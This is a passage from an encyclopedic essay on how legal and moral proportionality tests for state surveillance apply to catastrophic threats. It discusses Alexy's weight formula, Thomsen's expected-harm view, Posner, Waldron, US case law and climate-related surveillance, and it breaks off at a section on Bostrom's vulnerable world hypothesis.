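# Proportionality of Surveillance Powers When the Threatened Harm Is Catastrophic

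## Surveillance powers and the proportionality test

Proportionality is a principle of constitutional and human rights law under which a state may limit a right only as far as the good it pursues justifies the limit. Courts across Europe apply it to surveillance powers, which are legal powers to collect, keep or analyse information about people without their consent. Moral philosophers have their own version. Both versions were developed to deal with war, ordinary crime and terrorism, and it is not obvious what either permits when the threatened harm is much larger, such as an engineered disease that could kill a large share of humanity. A larger danger seems to justify more surveillance, but how much more depends a good deal on how the test works, particularly on where it takes the size of the harm into account.

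### Kinds of surveillance

In targeted surveillance, officials watch named people or places on grounds specific to them; a wiretap on a murder suspect's phone is the standard case. In bulk surveillance, they collect or retain data about many people, most of whom are not suspects. Police mostly use targeted measures to gather evidence about people they can already identify or describe. Intelligence services, as Rojszczak explains in *Bulk Surveillance, Democracy and Human Rights Law in Europe*, collect large volumes of data to find patterns that might reveal unknown threats. They therefore always collect a great deal that turns out to be useless. Bulk powers matter for catastrophic threats because the attacker a government fears most may be someone it has never heard of.

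Surveillance also happens in stages, and a law can treat each stage differently. *SURVEILLE Paper Assessing Surveillance in the Context of Preventing a Terrorist Act* (van Gulijk, Cayford and colleagues, 2014), from an EU-funded project of engineers, ethicists and lawyers, illustrates the stages with a fictional but realistic case. In the collection stage, an intelligence agency attaches a splitter to a submarine cable and copies everything that passes through it. In the retention stage, a buffer holds the content of communications for three days and the metadata (who contacted whom, when and from where) for thirty. In the automated analysis stage, software searches the buffer for "selectors" such as phone numbers, keywords or the use of a particular encryption method. Matches go into a separate database for five years, and the rest is deleted. Finally, in the human inspection stage, analysts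 look through the contacts of a small group and decide who might be a real suspect.

There is disagreement over whether the early stages of interception count as an intrusion when no person ever reads the data. Some defenders of British cable interception argue that selectors make it targeted, because only data that matches them goes any further. Rojszczak rejects this because nobody can search a data set without first having access to it. Where one service controls both the cable and the choice of selectors, filtering is just a later step in processing everyone's data. Sweden has tried to address this objection by giving control of interception to a separate inspectorate, which acts under a court-approved order. Rojszczak's argument seems right about the risk of misuse, since a service that holds the data can change its selectors at any time, but it does not settle how much an unread record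 harms the person it describes.

### What privacy protects

The most obvious interest is control over facts that other people could use against you. Macnish (2015), in *Justifying Surveillance*, notes that a phone's location can reveal visits to a doctor, or attendance at worship on a Friday, Saturday or Sunday, and so the owner's religion. Governments have persecuted people over such facts. Surveillance can also have a "chilling effect", as people who believe the state may be watching avoid politics or stop sharing their views, even if no official ever uses the data. Scheinin and Sorell (2015), in *Synthesis report from WP4*, a later SURVEILLE document, list the rights that surveillance can damage, including freedom of expression, association, assembly, movement and religion, and freedom from discrimination. They think a careful assessment of privacy and data protection is usually a good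 proxy for assessing the other rights.

### The four steps, applied to location data

Suppose a law requires phone companies to keep the location records of every phone for a year, and allows the security service to search them to prevent terrorist attacks. The companies would hold some of these records anyway, since, as the civil liberties campaign group Liberties notes, they have long recorded where calls come from in the normal course of business. The law adds a guaranteed year of storage and a way for the state to access the records.

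A court first asks whether a surveillance power serves a legitimate aim. Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, for instance, allows limits on rights when those limits serve a recognised general interest or protect the rights of others. Preventing an attack qualifies whether the attack would kill five people or five million, so the scale of the threatened harm makes little difference at this stage.

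The next requirement is suitability, which a measure meets if it advances its aim at all. Robert Alexy, the German legal theorist whose account of the test is the most influential, regards this requirement as easy to meet. His example of a failure, in *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*, is a German law that made falconers pass a shooting examination. The retention law passes because location records help investigators reconstruct a suspect's movements. Suitability depends more on the kind of threat than on its size. A year of phone locations might reveal a cell that meets in person but almost nothing about someone who works alone at home.

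A measure is necessary only if no less intrusive one would achieve the aim equally well. The German Constitutional Court struck down a ban on puffed-rice Easter rabbits, which customers might mistake for chocolate, because a label would have protected them just as well. For location data, the obvious alternative is to keep records only for suspects, from the day suspicion arises. The government will answer that this loses the records from the months before anyone suspected them. On a strict reading that answer is enough, because the alternative must work as well as the broad measure. Lawyers disagree about how demanding the necessity requirement is, and *Clarifying the Necessity Requirement in Proportionality Testing* (2025) examines whether the law requires a *less* intrusive means or the *least* intrusive one.

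This comparison formally excludes the size of the harm, but the strict reading only postpones considering it. If narrow retention would stop nine of every ten plots that full retention would stop, the benefit of the extra intrusion on everyone else is stopping the tenth plot, and the value of that depends on what the plot would have done.

At the balancing stage, the court weighs the intrusion against the protection gained, so the size of the threatened harm matters directly. The court must compare the intrusion of tracking a whole population's movements for a year with the harm averted, taking into account any doubt about that harm. The intrusion may be heavier than the single law suggests. *Surveillance Calculus* (2022), a paper on cumulative surveillance, quotes the German Constitutional Court's warning that lawmakers considering new retention duties must take account of all existing data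 collections. The Court of Justice of the European Union declared the EU's Data Retention Directive invalid on 8 April 2014.

In the textbook version of the test, a court applies the steps in strict order and can stop as soon as a measure fails one, because that makes the measure unlawful. According to Strasbourg Observers (2013), a commentary site on the European Court of Human Rights, that court seldom tests necessity separately and generally weighs the existence of a less intrusive measure as one factor among others. The difference could be considerable for very large harms. Under the strict order, a less intrusive and equally effective alternative defeats the law however terrible the threat, but if the court weighs everything together, a terrible enough threat might outweigh the state's failure to use that alternative.

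In addition to the four steps, Article 52(1) requires that any limitation respect the "essence" of the right. Scheinin and Sorell treat this as a separate test, and a measure that fails it is ruled out without any weighing.

### Alexy's weight formula

Critics of balancing, Jürgen Habermas among them, have complained that judges weigh by instinct and call it reasoning. Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, replies with a formula that sets out which judgements a court has to make and how they fit together. With *i* for the right the state limits (here privacy) and *j* for the interest it protects (here security), it runs:

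Wᵢ,ⱼ = (Iᵢ × Wᵢ × Rᵢ) ÷ (Iⱼ × Wⱼ × Rⱼ)

The variable I is the intensity of interference. For privacy, it is how severely the measure intrudes in this case. For security, it is how badly security would suffer if the state did not use the measure, and this is where the size of the threatened harm enters the formula. Alexy grades both as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4).

W with a single subscript is a principle's abstract weight, its importance apart from any particular case. The right to life, for example, has more abstract weight than a general freedom to do as one likes. If two principles have equal abstract weight, the terms cancel and a court can ignore these weights.

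R is the reliability of the empirical premises, meaning the factual assumptions about how the measure affects each side. Reliable premises score 1, plausible ones 1/2, and premises that are merely not evidently false 1/4.

The result, Wᵢ,ⱼ, is the weight of privacy relative to security in the particular case. If it is above 1, privacy prevails and the measure is unconstitutional; if it is below 1, security prevails. A result of exactly 1 is a stalemate, which leaves the legislature free to act or not. Health warnings on cigarette packets are an easy case. They place a light burden on tobacco firms and address a serious risk to health, so the result is 1/4 and the warnings are constitutional.

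The reliability terms express Alexy's second law of balancing, under which graver intrusions on a right require more certain premises. Reliability is different from probability, since a government can have excellent evidence that a risk is one in a hundred or very poor evidence that it is one in two. The formula has no separate term for probability, so a court has to include it in one of the others.

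Now take the location law. Grade the intrusion as serious (4) and certain (1), because the law undoubtedly applies to everyone. Let the threat be serious as well (4), but suppose the case for thinking that an attack is coming, and that location records would stop it, is only not evidently false (1/4). With equal abstract weights:

(4 × 1) ÷ (4 × 1/4) = 4

Privacy prevails comfortably. If the government's premises improve to plausible, the ratio drops to 2 and privacy still prevails. The ratio falls to 1, its minimum, only if the premises are fully reliable. That is a stalemate, and parliament may choose. On this scale, a serious and certain intrusion never loses to a threat of equal abstract weight, however large the threat is.

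Lighter intrusions can be justified by less certain evidence of a threat. A moderate intrusion set against a serious and plausible threat gives (2 × 1) ÷ (4 × 1/2) = 1, which means the two sides weigh the same. Alexy finds this pattern in the German cannabis ruling, where the Constitutional Court upheld a criminal ban although it regarded the legislature's factual premises as no more than maintainable. He infers that the ban can have been at most a moderate interference with liberty.

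The result in the location example depends on the assumption that life and privacy have equal abstract weights. If life is given a 4 and privacy a 1, the weakly supported threat produces a stalemate: (4 × 1 × 1) ÷ (4 × 4 × 1/4) = 1. A government facing a possible catastrophe therefore has good reason to contest the assumption of equal weights.

For catastrophic harms, the scale itself is the bigger problem, because it gives the same score of 4 to a plot to destroy a city, a plot to destroy civilisation and, presumably, a bomb in a crowded market. Alexy does offer a finer scale, which divides each of the three grades into three and gives the nine classes values that double from 1 to 256. This can change the result. Suppose the location law is at the bottom of the serious range (64), the destroyed city in the middle (128) and the destroyed civilisation at the top (256), and both threats have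 a reliability of 1/4. For the city, the result is 64 ÷ 32 = 2, so the law fails. For civilisation, it is 64 ÷ 64 = 1, so the legislature may keep the law.

Even the finer scale separates the two harms by only a factor of two, though one might kill a million people and the other more than a billion. A court could also reasonably put the harm to the city in the top class, and then the two would score the same. Alexy opposes a longer scale because a third round of division would produce labels like "seriously slightly moderate", and he argues that judges cannot justify a classification that nobody understands. This seems sensible for ordinary constitutional cases, but it means the formula distinguishes poorly between catastrophic harms. It also distinguishes poorly between degrees of weak evidence, since a weak suspicion and a far-fetched one both score 1/4, although Alexy allows that a court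 could refine the reliability grades too.

This would not trouble him much, since he presents the numbers as an illustration and insists that the real premises are judgements that must be defended in words. Others have taken the arithmetic more literally. Scheinin's *Appendix to Guest Post by Martin Scheinin, EU-Funded Study* describes how the SURVEILLE lawyers adapted the formula to score surveillance methods. They multiplied the importance of the right by the depth of the intrusion, each scored 1, 2 or 4, and then by a reliability factor of 1/2, 3/4 or 1, for a maximum of 16. Just Security's *EU Funded Study Electronic Mass Surveillance Fails Drastically* reports that tapping the submarine cable scored the full 16 for intrusion and 5 out of 10 for usability. The team took any intrusion score above 10 to mean that no justification was available. The intrusion score does not include the size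 of the attack, so the cable tap is ruled out whether the plotters have a rifle or a biological weapon. Yet in the ethical part of their report, Scheinin and Sorell make the choice of measures depend on the size and imminence of the threat, which is hard to reconcile with the scoring when the threatened harm is catastrophic.

### The moral version

Surveillance can be legal and still wrong, so philosophers have asked what justifies it. Kevin Macnish proposes eight conditions adapted from just war theory, the tradition of argument about when it is right to fight and by what means. Those who carry out surveillance need a just cause, and must act for that cause rather than use it as a pretext. They need proper authority, and must declare what they are doing to someone, typically a judge, though not to the person they are watching. The operation must have some chance of success. It must be necessary,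 meaning that there is no less harmful way to get the information, and its harms must be proportionate to what occasioned it. It must also discriminate between people who have given grounds for suspicion and people who have not. Macnish finds the mass collection of phone metadata questionable on this last condition, which the size of the threat does not obviously affect.

Proportionality and necessity are easy to confuse, and Macnish uses an example to distinguish them in *An Eye for an Eye* (2015). A superstitious man is trying to kill you. Killing him in self-defence would be proportionate, but you know he will stop if you say "abracadabra" three times, so killing him is unnecessary and therefore wrong. Likewise, surveillance must be necessary however great the harm it is meant to prevent. Collecting a year of everyone's location data might be proportionate to a plot to release a deadly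 virus, but it would still be unjustified if screening buyers of the virus would stop the plot equally well.

Following the philosopher Thomas Hurka's work on war, Macnish also limits the benefits that count toward proportionality to those that are part of the just cause or support it. This excludes creating jobs for surveillance staff and preventing crimes for which there is no evidence. For example, a burglar's offences may be too minor to justify surveillance, but if officials could also count the bare possibility that he is a terrorist, they could justify watching anyone. This matters for catastrophic threats because a small chance of an enormous harm could tip the balance toward surveillance in every case.

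On the other side, he counts every foreseeable harm, however distant, including a slow loss of trust in a society that has grown used to being watched. He gives less weight to harm to people who have given good reason for suspicion than to harm to others. In unclear cases he would presume the surveillance disproportionate, though he grants that this is controversial. *The teleological account of proportional surveillance* finds difficulties both in similar restrictions on which goods count and in requirements that the good exceed the harm.

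Most people caught up in bulk surveillance have given no grounds for suspicion. Just war theory would call them non-liable, meaning they have done nothing that makes them a proper target. *Out of Proportion* (Rønn and Lippert-Rasmussen, 2020) proposes a separate concept, "wide proportionality+", for intentional intrusion on such people.

### A ladder of harms, and five positions

Threatened harms differ so much in size that it helps to sort them into four levels. The boundaries of the lower three are rough. The top level uses a definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose first criterion equates to about 1.2 billion deaths at today's population.

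| Rung | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Single attack | A bombing or shooting that kills up to a few dozen people |
| Mass-casualty attack | Hundreds or thousands of deaths, as on 11 September 2001 |
| National disaster | Hundreds of thousands of deaths or more, such as the destruction of a city |
| Civilisational devastation | A disaster no less destructive than losing 15 per cent of humanity, or than world GDP falling by more than half for over ten years |

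Almost everyone accepts some surveillance to counter lesser threats, but people disagree about what changes as the threat grows. On one view, the amount of permissible surveillance simply rises with expected harm (the size of a harm multiplied by its probability). *An Unexceptional Theory of Morally Proportional Surveillance in Exceptional Circumstances* defends a continuous spectrum of this sort. Others believe that a supreme emergency, a threat so extreme and so close that ordinary moral limits no longer bind in full, differs in kind from lesser threats. The German Constitutional Court has taken a stricter line, which Gorzoni analyses in *Structuring balancing within rational standards*. Ruling on a search through the records of some 5.2 million people after September 2001, the court held that even a grave threat justifies such a search only if facts point to a specific danger. Other lawyers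 and judges focus more on safeguards, such as independent authorisation and review, than on the size of the threat. Some critics regard mass surveillance as a catastrophic risk in its own right, because a government able to watch everyone might become impossible to remove.

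## The view that permissible surveillance grows with expected harm

One view holds that surveillance is permissible whenever it does at least as much good as harm, in emergencies as at any other time. A threat to a city therefore permits more surveillance than a threat to a market square, and a threat to a billion people permits more still. Frej Klem Thomsen, a researcher at the Danish Institute for Human Rights, calls this the "quantitative difference view" in *An Unexceptional Theory of Morally Proportional Surveillance in Exceptional Circumstances*, which he drafted in 2020, when many governments were using phone location data to trace coronavirus infections. He objects mainly that the rival view, on which the rule itself loosens above some threshold, treats almost identical threats very differently.

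### Thomsen's rule

In *The teleological account of proportional surveillance*, Thomsen holds that an act of surveillance is proportional if and only if it does at least as much good as bad. The good might be preventing deaths or crimes. The bad includes the time and money surveillance takes, the stress and loss of trust it causes, the mistakes officials make because of misleading information, and the chilling effect on lawful politics. The account is "teleological" because proportionality depends on results. Thomsen does not claim that only results matter in ethics, and he allows that proportional surveillance might still be wrong for another reason, such as a bad motive.

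Thomsen uses well-being as a common measure to compare a death with a loss of privacy. On his account, losing privacy is bad because of its effects on people, such as exposing them to blackmail or deterring them from seeing a doctor. Many people think that being watched wrongs you even if it has no further effects, and they will think his account leaves something out. His rule is compatible with other accounts of value, including theirs, but applying it would then require someone to decide how many unnoticed intrusions are as bad as one death, which the rule doesn't specify.

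The continuous view is compatible with different ratios of good to harm. Someone could hold it and still require surveillance to do twice as much good as harm, provided the same ratio applied to a burglary and to a pandemic. Thomsen sees no reason to require more good than harm. Macnish would presume surveillance disproportionate in unclear cases because its harms are real, but Thomsen answers that its benefits are real too. Always avoiding surveillance that might do more harm than good would be very risk-averse.

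Thomsen also rejects Macnish's limit on which benefits count. Suppose a country could justifiably fight a humanitarian war in either of two places but not both, and one of the wars would also open trade routes that lift its own people out of poverty. Thomsen thinks the trade is at least a reason to choose that war, so it must be relevant. The example is persuasive in showing that such benefits can break ties. Macnish worries that if every benefit counts, a watcher's voyeuristic pleasure could outweigh the harm to the person watched. Thomsen answers that a theory of value can give such pleasure no weight.

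The choice of baseline affects the result as much as the choice of benefits. Thomsen measures goods and bads against what would have happened without the surveillance, which may differ from what was happening before it. In his example, police install cameras throughout a city troubled by riots, and crime falls moderately. Unknown to them, the public mood was already improving, and the cameras caused so much resentment that crime fell less than it would have without them. A before-and-after comparison would wrongly count the cameras as a success. The same test applies to an official who takes over an existing programme and could stop it, so a surveillance power must still do more good than harm after the threat that prompted it has faded.

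Under Thomsen's own version of the rule, whether surveillance is proportionate depends on what actually happens, whatever the odds were beforehand. If a woman behaves so strangely that any reasonable observer would suspect her of serious mischief, but she is innocent, watching her was disproportionate, though nobody is to blame. If a catastrophe has a yearly chance of one in a million, surveillance to prevent it will turn out in almost every year to have prevented nothing, and so to have been disproportionate. A government cannot use this version to guide its decisions. Thomsen accepts that informed people disagree here and invites those who prefer probabilities to read the rule in terms of probable goods and bads. The view that permissible surveillance grows with expected harm depends on that reading.

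### An example with numbers

Consider two threats and a measure that would halve the risk of either.

| | Threat A | Threat B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths if it happens | 100 | 1 billion |
| Chance in a given year | 10 per cent | 1 in a million |
| Expected deaths a year | 10 | 1,000 |
| Expected lives saved a year by halving the risk | 5 | 500 |

Threat A is a bad terrorist attack, and threat B is a disaster just short of civilisational devastation. Most people would worry more about A in any given year, since B will almost certainly not happen in their lifetimes. On the continuous view, B still justifies an intrusion up to 100 times as harmful as the one A justifies, because halving the risk of B saves 100 times as many expected lives.

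To estimate how much intrusion this view permits, suppose a government values preventing one death at $10 million and the measure would cover 100 million people. Halving threat A is then worth $50 million a year, or 50 cents for each person watched. Halving threat B is worth $5 billion a year, or $50 each. If the average person would pay more than $50 a year to be free of the measure, it is disproportionate on this view even against B, which threatens a billion people. The view would therefore allow a good deal of mild surveillance against B, but it could easily rule out a measure that people seriously minded.

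Small changes to the assumptions change the result a lot. A measure that reduced the risk of B by only one per cent would save 10 expected lives, the same as eliminating threat A. The result also depends on whose lives a government counts. If B would kill people evenly around the world, a country with one per cent of the world's population would save only 5 expected lives among its own citizens by halving the risk, the same as by halving threat A at home. Almost the whole case for extra surveillance would then depend on what the country owes to foreigners. However, counting deaths treats a billion deaths as exactly a million times as bad as a thousand, and anyone who thinks the collapse of a civilisation is a further loss would give B more weight. The one-in-a-million probability of B is also a guess that nobody could check against experience.

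### Why necessity might replace proportionality

Meeting Thomsen's rule is not enough to justify surveillance. In his example, police hunting a serial killer want to hide cameras and microphones in all of a city's public spaces. Stopping the killer might be worth that much surveillance, but a court rightly refuses because the police could follow a handful of suspects instead.

Philosophers usually explain such cases by adding a separate condition of necessity. Thomsen, drawing on Seth Lazar's work on self-defence, argues that a sensible necessity condition makes a separate proportionality condition redundant. Necessity has to allow a small loss of protection in exchange for a large reduction in harm. The strict version of necessity does not allow this, because it compares only measures that achieve the aim equally well. Suppose you could escape an attacker unharmed by killing him, or you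 could stun him and suffer a mild blow to the shoulder. Stunning him protects you slightly less well, so the strict version does not count it as an alternative and wrongly treats killing him as necessary.

A test that compares surveillance with less protective alternatives must consider all of them, including doing nothing. The option with the best balance of good over bad will then be at least as good as doing nothing, which is all that proportionality originally required. Thomsen therefore favours what he calls wide proportionality, which compares surveillance with its alternatives as well as with inaction. He would keep the simpler comparison with inaction alone as a quick way to reject bad proposals.

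With this change, a broad measure that is unjustified against a small threat can be justified against a larger one. Suppose that keeping everyone's location records would save 500 expected lives a year but do privacy harm equivalent to losing 400 lives. Keeping only suspects' records would save 450 and do harm equivalent to losing 50. The broad measure has a net benefit of 100 lives, but the narrow one has a net benefit of 400, so the broad one is unjustified. If the threat were ten times as large and the privacy harms stayed the same, the net benefit would be 4,600 for the broad measure and 4,450 for the narrow one. With these figures, the broad measure becomes the better choice once it would save more than 3,500 expected lives a year.

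On the strict legal reading, the narrow measure would not count as an alternative in either case, because it stops fewer plots. Thomsen's version of necessity is therefore harder for broad surveillance to meet when the threat is modest and easier when the threat is enormous. It also leaves unclear how widely to look for alternatives. If they include spending the same money on vaccines or hospitals, a surveillance programme could do more good than harm and still fail the necessity condition. Thomsen concedes that without some limit on which alternatives count, the condition becomes the consequentialist demand that an agent always do whatever has the best results.

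### Gravity and improbability in American law

American judges were reasoning similarly by the middle of the twentieth century. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and police ordinarily need grounds for suspecting the particular person they stop. In *Brinegar v. United States* (1949), the US Supreme Court upheld the search of a suspected bootlegger's car. Justice Robert Jackson dissented, and he thought any exceptions to the amendment should depend partly on the gravity of the offence. If a child were kidnapped and officers searched every car leaving the neighbourhood, he would "strive hard" to uphold the search, even though the officers might have no grounds for suspecting any particular driver, but he would not do so "to salvage a few bottles of bourbon".

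Jackson's example gives limited support to the idea that a graver harm can justify searching people who are not suspects. He assumed that a child was known to be missing and that the roadblock might be the only way to save her, so the threat was certain and immediate. In the same opinion he called uncontrolled search and seizure one of the first weapons of every arbitrary government, and he warned that officers would push any power to search without a warrant to its limit.

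The nearest thing to a formula for expected harm comes from a free speech case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dennis v. United States* (1951). A jury had convicted leaders of the American Communist Party of conspiring to advocate the violent overthrow of the government. Under earlier rulings, the state could punish speech only if it created a "clear and present danger". The encyclopedia entry *Dennis v. United States* explains that this left the appeals judge Learned Hand in a dilemma, because the government had presented no evidence of a present danger of revolution. Hand restated the test as whether the "gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justified the restriction needed to avoid the danger. Four Supreme Court justices adopted his wording, and the Court upheld the convictions.

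Read literally, Hand's test weighs the burden of a restriction against the expected harm, as does his formula for negligence from a 1947 case about a barge. A sufficiently grave evil can then justify a restriction even if it is unlikely to occur. But the U.S. Supreme Court applied the test loosely. The same four justices refused to make probability of success the criterion, because even a doomed attempt at revolution would do great damage, and they never estimated the improbability that the test told them to discount by. *Dennis* illustrates the risk that a frightened court will concentrate on the gravity of a harm and give little attention to its improbability. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Court adopted a much stricter test, under which a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if it is intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action.

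The U.S. Supreme Court considered roadblocks again in *Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000). In 1998 Indianapolis police set up six checkpoints to look for drugs, stopped 1,161 vehicles and arrested 104 people, about half of them for drug offences. The Court struck down the programme because its main purpose was ordinary crime control. According to the official summary of the ruling, the gravity of a threat does not alone determine what means the police may use. But the Court added that the Fourth Amendment would almost certainly permit an appropriately tailored roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack.

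A supporter of the continuous view can explain both halves of this ruling, because a bomb threatens more harm than a bag of cocaine. The Court instead relied on the kind of purpose the police had. It had earlier approved checkpoints for drunk drivers and illegal immigration, neither of which is obviously graver than the drug trade. It also required that the terrorist attack be imminent, so its remark does not cover a virus that someone might release at some point in the next fifty years, even though the virus could have a far higher expected harm than a car bomb on its way downtown.

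### Richard Posner and the balance

The U.S. Supreme Court credited its terrorism example to the lower court's opinion, written by Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law. Posner had imagined a credible tip that an unidentified terrorist was driving a car full of dynamite towards the centre of Indianapolis. He wrote that police could then block every road into the city, even though they would stop thousands of drivers they did not suspect of anything.

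Posner later applied this kind of reasoning to larger dangers in two books. *Catastrophe* (2004) argues that governments neglect very unlikely but enormous disasters, such as asteroid strikes and bioterrorism, and should subject them to cost-benefit analysis. The analysis counts losses of civil liberty as costs, which a large enough danger can outweigh. When nobody knows the probability of a disaster, Posner suggests dividing what a society spends on prevention by the damage the disaster would do, which gives the probability that the spending implies. The same method can be applied to surveillance. On the earlier assumptions, a measure that cost each of 100 million people the equivalent of $500 a year, and halved the risk of a billion deaths, would be worth having if the yearly chance was above one in 100,000. A government that proposed the measure would at least have to say that it believed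 the risk was that high.

In *Not a Suicide Pact* (2006), Posner weighs individual rights against the safety of the community after the attacks of September 2001, and argues that courts should adjust the weights as the danger changes. On this basis he defends the National Security Agency's programme of electronic surveillance without warrants. Harcourt (2007), in *Judge Richard Posner on Civil Liberties*, points out how much this leaves to the judge. Posner admits that the weights are "inescapably subjective" and depend partly on a judge's temperament and experience. He also writes that people give more weight to safety the more endangered they *feel*. That describes how courts behave after an attack, but fear can differ from expected harm, and people may fear a threat far too little if nobody has experienced it.

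Posner was more cautious as a judge than as an author. He had voted to stop the Indianapolis checkpoints, although he thought they would probably pass if a court compared the costs and benefits of the whole programme. He reasoned that nobody can quantify the costs and benefits of most policing, so judges who reviewed whole programmes this way might allow "deep inroads into privacy", even policing methods associated with totalitarian states. For ordinary crime he therefore required suspicion of the individual, whatever the balance of interests, and kept cost-benefit analysis for exceptions such as the car full of dynamite. Harcourt concludes that the choice between requiring individual suspicion and reviewing the whole programme practically decides the case, because programme-wide review almost always favours the government.

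Posner's rule changes the method of review when the danger becomes exceptional, so it is not really a continuous view. Frank Easterbrook, who dissented in the appeals court, came closer to one. He would have compared the benefits and drawbacks of every roadblock, and he noted that courts had already approved checkpoints with success rates much lower than Indianapolis's roughly 9 per cent. A defender of the continuous view could still accept Posner's rule as a practical device. If courts are bad at estimating the benefits of routine policing, requiring individual suspicion may produce better results over time than weighing each programme. But that defence applies just as well to catastrophic threats, where the benefits of policing are even harder to estimate.

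### Posner and Vermeule's trade-off thesis

The law professors Eric Posner (Richard's son) and Adrian Vermeule develop the idea of a trade-off more systematically in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They picture a frontier of the best available combinations of security and liberty. A government with a badly designed policy is inside the frontier and could have more of one without losing any of the other, but once it reaches the frontier it can only gain security by giving up liberty. When a new threat makes security more valuable, a rational government moves along the frontier towards more security, and it should move back when the threat passes.

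Posner and Vermeule would also reject surveillance that harms liberty without improving security, because such a policy lies inside the frontier. Examples of it therefore don't refute their view. A critic has to show that real governments are often inside the frontier. On this point, their argument depends on a second claim, that courts should largely defer to the executive in an emergency. They think officials have better information than judges and can act faster, and they doubt that panic or prejudice distorts decisions more in emergencies than in normal times.

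The deference is much harder to accept than the trade-off. An intelligence service knows more than a judge about the threat, but the surveillance mostly burdens other people, and the service has an interest in keeping its powers. Someone could agree that permissible surveillance grows with expected harm and still want an outsider to check the estimate, particularly when the harm is so large that slightly exaggerating its probability would justify much more surveillance.

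### The climate argument

Most of this debate is about terrorism, where the threat is rare and deliberate. Menges (2024), in *Climate change and state interference*, asks whether a wealthy democracy could put its citizens' privacy at risk to fight climate change. One measure he considers is tracking every car in the country to plan charging points and discourage speeding. Another is watching areas prone to wildfires, perhaps with drones, since people started 84 per cent of wildfires in the United States between 1992 and 2012. He assumes that the measures would work and that the people under surveillance have done nothing to forfeit their rights.

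He shows that climate change threatens the same goods for which people usually value privacy. Privacy helps people form close relationships by letting them choose what to share with whom. But people who have to leave a flooded or overheated region lose neighbours and friends, and those who end up in crowded camps have little privacy left. Privacy also protects people from unjust discrimination, and climate change falls hardest on those who did least to cause it. African countries produce only 2 to 3 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions but already suffer disproportionately. This is a clever way to avoid comparing privacy with lives, because some of the same goods are at stake on both sides.

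A common objection to mass surveillance is that a powerful state is more dangerous than the threat it claims to fight. Menges replies that climate disasters can leave weak states unable to feed or protect their citizens, which is also very dangerous. He argues that independent judges and a free press can restrain a powerful state, but nothing comparable makes a collapsing state safe. His reply compares a powerful state that works well with a weak one that has failed. A fairer comparison would include the chance that the restraints on the powerful state fail.

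Another objection is that the argument would justify too much surveillance. If it lets the state track cars, it seems to let the state monitor food waste, flights and the inside of people's homes too. Menges answers with a case of self-defence. You might be justified in breaking an innocent person's finger if that were the only way to stop him from breaking your children's fingers, but not in torturing him to death. Menges concludes that there is a limit, even if nobody can say exactly where, and that each further measure needs its own assessment. He accepts that this procedure could approve drastic measures, and is inclined to think that a problem as large as climate change may call for them.

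Menges argues only that the measures could be proportionate. He leaves open whether they are necessary, and guesses that those that risk privacy are not necessary yet. Proportionality is also easier to argue for climate change than for an engineered pandemic. Climate change is already happening, so the argument does not depend on multiplying a huge harm by a tiny probability. Almost everyone also contributes to climate change, whereas surveillance to prevent an engineered pandemic would watch everyone to find a few hidden culprits.

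### Waldron's objections to balance

*Security and Liberty*, published in 2003 by the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, is the best-known criticism of this way of thinking. Waldron objects to the image of a balance between security and liberty because it makes it seem obvious that more danger means less liberty, and because it hides several questions that should be debated. He does not deny that circumstances can change what a government may do.

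One of them is who loses liberty and who gains security. After September 2001, the heaviest burdens in the United States fell on Muslims and people from the Middle East, many of them foreigners, while the majority enjoyed most of the extra security. Saying that "we" must give up some liberty to be safer hides this difference, as does weighing total liberty against total security. In the earlier example, halving threat B was worth $50 for each of 100 million people, or $5 billion in total. A programme could impose that same total by costing everyone $50, or by costing one million people $5,000 each and the rest nothing. Thomsen's rule, applied to plain totals, approves both programmes or neither.

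Part of the reply is that Thomsen's rule does not have to use plain totals. He leaves the theory of value open and allows, for example, that harm to someone who is liable to surveillance might count for less. By the same reasoning, a burden concentrated on an innocent minority might count for more. This answers the charge that the view must ignore distribution, but the rule's results would then depend largely on a principle of fairness that the rule itself does not contain.

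Large threats also change who benefits from surveillance. A bomb may threaten mainly one group, but a pandemic that could kill a billion people threatens the people under surveillance along with everyone else. Bulk collection also affects the whole population, much as the Indianapolis checkpoints stopped cars regardless of who was driving. The argument that the same people benefit from surveillance and bear its burden seems fair for collection, but it is weaker for later stages, because analysts choose whom to examine more closely and mistaken suspicion harms particular people.

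Waldron also asks a more fundamental question, whether anyone may trade rights at all. On one influential view, rights exist to protect a person from having to give way whenever others would benefit. If a right shrinks each time the benefit of infringing it grows, it seems to add no protection beyond what the person's interests already had. Someone who holds this view might accept that the state can limit privacy to protect other rights, but never merely because the total benefit is large enough.

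Menges replies that people threatened by climate change also have rights, including a right that wealthy states stop contributing to harm against them, so the conflict is between one right and another. This is a strong argument about emissions, which wealthy states do produce. It is harder to apply to a terrorist with a virus, because a state that fails to catch him has not contributed to the attack in the same way. Whether this difference matters depends on whether doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Many defenders of rights rely on that distinction, but Thomsen is sceptical of it.

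A more modest reply is that the law already treats privacy as a right that sufficiently important aims can override. Few people would object to Jackson's roadblock for the kidnapped child, and anyone who accepts it has agreed that a grave enough harm can justify searching innocent people. Waldron could accept the roadblock too, because it is brief, it treats every driver alike, and the child is in danger now. But the example does not show that a permanent programme is also acceptable when the danger is a small probability of very many deaths.

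Waldron also asks whether a loss of liberty makes anyone safer or only shows that the government is doing something, and he points out that a state with more power to stop terrorists has more power to harm its own citizens. Thomsen can accept both points, since useless surveillance has no benefits and abuse by the state is one of the harms to be weighed. But the risk of abuse may grow with the surveillance. If a system able to prevent a billion deaths would also make a lasting tyranny more likely, both sides of the calculation contain a small probability of an enormous harm, and a greater threatened harm no longer automatically favours more surveillance.

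## The argument that some technologies would require universal surveillance

A rule that allows more surveillance as expected harm grows could still stop well short of watching everyone, because narrower measures often prevent most of the harm while intruding much less on privacy. But narrower measures might not be enough for some threats, as Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He is concerned less with existing terrorism than with future inventions that might let almost anyone cause mass destruction.

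### The urn and the easy bomb

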